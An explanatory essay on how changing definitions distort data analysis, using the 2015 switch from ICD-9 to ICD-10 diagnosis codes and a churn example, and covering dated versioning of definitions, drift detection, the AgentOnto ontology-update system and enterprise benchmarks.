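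*Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks* (2026), a study of the eighteenth-century revolution in chemistry, distinguishes giving a concept new words or new senses from replacing a whole system of concepts. US health care made the second kind of change in a single month.

### The 2015 change of diagnosis codes

In October 2015, US hospitals and doctors switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, the ninth and tenth revisions of a standard list of diagnosis codes. The number of codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486. Few analysts work with so many codes directly. Most use classification systems that sort the codes into categories such as "acute myocardial infarction" (heart attack). The categories mostly kept their names after the switch, but the systems' builders had to decide which new codes belonged in each.

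Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, measured what happened next. They used insurance claims from 2010 to 2017, covering at least 18 million people in every month. For each category they fitted two straight lines, one on each side of the switch:

rate = a + b × t + c × after + d × (t × after) + an adjustment for the month of the year

Here t is the number of months since the switch (negative before it), and "after" is 0 before October 2015 and 1 from then on. So c measures a sudden jump, and d measures a change in the trend.

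About one category in six jumped or fell by at least 20% at once: 20 of the 127 in a system that the US health department uses to share out money between insurers, and 46 of the 282 in a system from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Some of the largest changes were in the payment system:

| Category | People per 10,000, September 2015 | Jump at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Acute myocardial infarction | 0.88 | +131.5% |
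| Unstable angina and similar heart disease | 2.85 | −31.6% |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 27.52 | +92.4% |
| Diabetes without complications | 116.77 | −19.1% |
| Completed pregnancy with complications | 5.17 | −54.5% |

The payment system's heart-attack category more than doubled suddenly because it had started to include non-STEMI, a common type of heart attack it had previously left out. The category gained about 1.16 people per 10,000 while the unstable angina category lost about 0.90, so many of the extra cases probably came from unstable angina. AHRQ's system had always counted non-STEMI as a heart attack, and its heart-attack category showed no meaningful change.

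Diabetes has a different explanation. Under the old list, a doctor recorded diabetes and low blood sugar with two codes, and the patient might still count as having no complications. The new list has one code for the combination, and the payment system classifies it as diabetes with complications.

An agent looking up the trend in heart attacks from 2014 to 2016 would have found valid codes, a category with the right name and a rise of over 130%. Nothing in the data would have indicated that the rise was artificial. Asking about circulatory disease as a whole would have been safer, because the broadest groups, the World Health Organization's chapters, showed no large changes.

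Translating the old codes into new ones would not have solved the problem. Ellis and colleagues cite an estimate that only 5% of the old codes have a one-to-one counterpart. The new codes also record details that the old ones never captured and no translation can recover, such as the week of pregnancy. A few categories kept drifting for more than a year after October 2015 because doctors rarely used some of the new codes until 2017.

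The size of the breaks depends on the data and the categories. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* reports breaks ranging from −8.9% to +10.9% among Medicare hospital patients, who are mostly over 65. Ellis and colleagues studied only privately insured people under 65, and a curved trend could look like a break in their straight-line model. But a curved trend can't explain why recorded heart attacks doubled in one classification and not in another when both used the same claims.

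### Versions and dated definitions

The basic remedy is to keep every definition, with the dates when it applied:

```
churned, version 1   no purchase for 90 days   until 30 June 2026
churned, version 2   no purchase for 60 days   from 1 July 2026
```

Suppose the shop has 1,000 customers. On 30 June, 200 of them have bought nothing for at least 90 days, and another 80 last bought something between 60 and 90 days ago. Churn is 20% under the 90-day definition and 28% under the 60-day one. Even if customers' habits don't change, a chart that uses the definition in force each month will jump by eight percentage points in July.

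The agent can't tell from dates alone which version to use. It needs version 1 to reproduce the June report, but it can use either version to find out whether customers became less loyal over the summer, as long as it applies the same one to the whole period. A careful agent would state which one it chose.

Ontology builders also have to decide whether a changed concept needs a new identifier or only a new version. *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* (2025) proposes a new identifier if the change affects a statement that fixes the term's meaning, and a new version if it affects only something like an explanatory note. By that rule, the 60-day definition needs a new identifier.

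*Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) measures the change instead. It represents each version of a concept as a vector z, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and calculates

change = 1 − cos(old z, new z)

If the change is large and speeding up, the concept gets a new identifier and a link to the old one, which stays in an archive for questions about earlier dates. Otherwise, the concept gets a new version.

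This could go wrong for the shop, because "no purchase for 90 days" and "no purchase for 60 days" are worded almost identically. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) makes the general point, about image labels, that a small change to a threshold can relabel many items, while a complete rewording may affect only a few.

It is more reliable to run both definitions on the same records. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) defines the affected records as

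affected = {z : old definition(z) ≠ new definition(z)}

For the shop, these are the 80 customers who last bought something between 60 and 90 days ago. The program can find them all without testing everyone, because customers who bought something in the last 60 days are active under both definitions and those with no purchase for 90 days have churned under both. The method requires two definitions that a program can run and records detailed enough for both. In the ICD switch, the records often lacked that detail.

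Agents also have to find the right version, which is hard when old ones are still available. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a project at Google, simulates companies in which events change the data over time. In its coffee shop, the till only starts recording milk type on day 3, so that column is empty for earlier sales. A memo on day 10 introduces a policy on free drinks for staff. In 64% of the 256 test tasks, the agent can come across outdated information about something it needs to know.

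All three models that Zhang and colleagues tested made mistakes on questions about how things stood at a particular time. Letting a model retrieve one document raised its accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points, and letting it search in several steps added another 12 to 20. The researchers deliberately included these difficulties, so the 64% is not an estimate for real companies. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), which also keeps superseded records in its simulated workplaces, likewise found that agents struggle with revised information.

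### Detecting a change that nobody announced

Versioning works only if someone records the change in a term's meaning. If a department quietly starts using a word differently, the first sign may be an odd number in a report.

The break test that Ellis and colleagues used can find such signs, but it finds many of them. It rejected a single straight line for 58% of the categories in both detailed systems, and even for 11 of the broad WHO chapters, where the changes were small. The test also can't distinguish a new definition from a new disease. The researchers knew the date of the switch in advance, and they read individual codes and coding guidance to explain the breaks.

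The comparison of several classifications suggests a better way to detect a changed definition. If one system shows a jump in heart attacks and another shows no jump in the same claims, a definition has probably changed. A company could run a similar check by keeping a fixed copy of an important measure's definition and calculating the measure under both that copy and the current definition.

*Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) reports that three widely known commercial monitoring tools detect shifts in the data but don't distinguish a change of meaning from an ordinary statistical change. The paper's design sorts alerts by cause, but its demonstration uses only synthetic codes. The paper also says that some alerts will probably be misclassified and need human review.

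Another group of methods compares successive versions of an ontology. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) names SemaDrift and OntoDrift as examples. These methods can detect when a concept's description changes, but not when a department changes its practice without updating the description. The usual term, *semantic drift*, covers both problems. *Monitoring Term Drift Based on Semantic Consistency in an Evolving Vector Field* (2015) uses it for concepts that shift as knowledge grows and for concepts that different communities reinterpret.

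A change in an ontology can also break whatever depends on it. *How do Ontology Mappings Change in the Life Sciences?* (2012) sorts changed concepts by whether the new version adds, removes or revises information, and studies how mappings between ontologies change as a result. A team could sort changes the same way to decide which mappings to review first. Automatic translation to SQL has a similar problem. *EvoSchema* (2026) reports that models trained on a fixed schema often perform worse when its tables and columns change.

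### How AgentOnto builds, uses and updates an ontology

AgentOnto treats gaps and changes as part of normal operation. Its design includes a way to decline a request and a test that every change to the ontology must pass. Three of its five authors work for the company Omaha AIGC. A consumer manufacturer and two other organisations use the system.

Pan and colleagues write the ontology at time t as

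O = (E, M, G)

E holds the business entities, their attributes and their relationships. M holds metric definitions, with formulas and conditions of use. G holds the mappings to tables, columns and joins. A language model builds all three from the database, business documents and worked examples. Each entry lists its sources, and a separate model call checks whether those sources support the entry.

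If the agent decides to answer a request, it writes a plan that refers to these entries. Before the software turns the plan into a query, a program checks that the entities exist, that the plan follows the rules for each metric and that every part has a mapping.

The researchers tested this on 606 requests about two public datasets, the World Bank's development indicators and US air-quality measurements. AgentOnto correctly handled 79.1% of the World Bank requests and 96.0% of the air-quality requests, an average of 87.5%. The best competing system, DIN-SQL, averaged 55.0% with the same language model.

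Part of that 32.5-point gap comes from declining to answer some requests, not from writing better queries. A quarter of the requests were unclear or unsupported, and DIN-SQL ran a query for 98% of all requests. A system that always answers can't score above about 75% on this test, however good its SQL is. It is fair to credit AgentOnto for declining, since confidently answering an unsupported request is the error an agent makes when it uses the nearest term.

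A second experiment gave different methods the same fixed ontology. A model that only read the ontology was right 51.4% of the time, and 50.9% of the results it returned were silent semantic errors. With AgentOnto's plan and check, accuracy was 95.9%, and 5.5% of returned results were silent semantic errors. The percentages imply that AgentOnto got 24 requests wrong and returned a plausible result each time, so the check didn't make the remaining mistakes visible.

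AgentOnto's accuracy depended heavily on how complete its ontology was. With a newly built ontology, its average accuracy was about 69%. In each of two preparation rounds before the main test, it wrote four practice tasks, looked for missing or incorrect entries, and fixed them. If the tests are otherwise comparable, this raised the average to 87.5%.

### Accepting or rejecting an update

An update to AgentOnto begins with confirmed feedback, which identifies a faulty entry, the required change and the evidence for it. The system makes the change in a trial copy of the ontology and runs two groups of checks. *Correction checks* are requests whose answers should change, and *retention checks* are requests whose answers should stay the same. The trial copy replaces the current ontology only if it passes every check.

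Suppose the shop says churn should now mean 60 days. A correction check might test whether the churn rate is now 28% instead of 20%, while a retention check might test whether total sales are unchanged. Someone has to sort the checks correctly, because if the old churn rate were among the retention checks, the system would reject a legitimate update.

Pan and colleagues tested updating on 22 pieces of feedback about the air-quality data, with 29 requests for each kind of behaviour:

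| Method | Reported problem fixed | Related requests right | Earlier correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 3.4% | 17.2% | 75.9% |
| Feedback added to the prompt | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Feedback stored as notes | 89.7% | 89.7% | 86.2% |
| AgentOnto | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The advantage over pasting the feedback into the prompt is three requests out of 29 in each of the first two columns, which could easily be chance. The last column is harder to interpret because the system lost seven of its 29 correct answers even with no update, as the language model's answers varied between runs. Some of the apparent damage from an update is therefore randomness.

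At the manufacturer, for example, AgentOnto failed four of 24 tasks because a rule for adding up market share across price segments was missing. It passed all 24 after someone confirmed the rule and added it.

The test has other limits. The researchers prepared 44 pieces of feedback but report results for only the 22 from one dataset. They built the reference answers with help from a model in the same family as the one AgentOnto uses. Retention checks protect only the behaviour that someone thought to check. Most importantly, the feedback is already confirmed when the system receives it, so the system can check whether a new definition does what its author wanted, but not whether the author was entitled to change it.

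### Who decides what a word means

*Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes broadband companies whose billing and network departments report different numbers of subscribers. It attributes the mismatch to the lack of a "single governed definition" and recommends one count with clear rules for trial, pending and suspended accounts, stored as code so that every change leaves a record.

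Recording definitions like code is sensible, but a single definition may be the wrong goal. Billing has reason to count suspended customers because they still have contracts, while the network department has reason to leave them out because they use no capacity. If the company adopts one department's definition for everyone, the other department gets a number that doesn't suit its work and may go back to keeping its own.

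The company could instead define billed subscribers and connected subscribers separately, with a rule that links them. If 300 of the 10,000 billed subscribers are suspended and another 200 people are on unbilled free trials, there should be 10,000 − 300 + 200 = 9,900 connected subscribers. If the network department counts 9,700, the company knows it has a data problem and not just a difference in definitions.

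A task in *Argo-Bench* (2026) shows how an agent can confuse two meanings of "member". The agent must determine whether discount offers paid off for members and non-members. A member whose card is declined loses the benefits after seven days, but the contract stays on file until someone cancels it weeks later. Only three models produced the right table. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, began with the contract dates, found 1,057 orders from supposed members who had received no benefits, and started again. Separate terms for having a contract and receiving benefits would have made the choice explicit from the start.

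Even with separate terms, the agent still has to ask what a user means by the plain word when they don't specify. A company can reduce the number of questions by setting a default for each department, but someone still has to choose the default for company-wide reports. That is a decision about authority, which no ontology can make. Even within the US health department, the payment system and the agency AHRQ counted different codes as a heart attack.

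In *The Case for a Semantic Layer*, Lefebvre, Wixom and colleagues (2026) recommend giving the layer an owner who is accountable for its quality and has a say when the company retires old data. They also advise building the layer step by step, starting with the most important data, which is roughly the opposite of Cyc's approach.

Few companies seem to be doing this work well. In a 2024 survey by the authors' research centre at MIT, only 21% of executives rated their organisation's data curation, which includes documenting data and maintaining ontologies, as somewhat or very well developed. Of those organisations, 46% rated themselves effective at making money from data, compared with 14% of the others. Executives supplied both ratings, and well-run companies may be good at both, so the difference isn't evidence that curation pays for itself. The centre's funders include Collibra, which sells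 data-catalogue software.

Software can do much of the routine upkeep. Healthcare IQ, a company described by Lefebvre and colleagues, harmonises hospitals' purchasing records, in which one hospital might write "Sterile Gauze Pad, 4x4" and another "SG-44-STR". Its dictionaries and rules automated 80% of the work of adding a new hospital. The other 20% recurs with every new customer, and people experienced in hospital purchasing and clinical care helped train the models used for the automated part. The manufacturer using AgentOnto added a second product line within a day, but Pan and colleagues don't report how long its staff take to confirm feedback.
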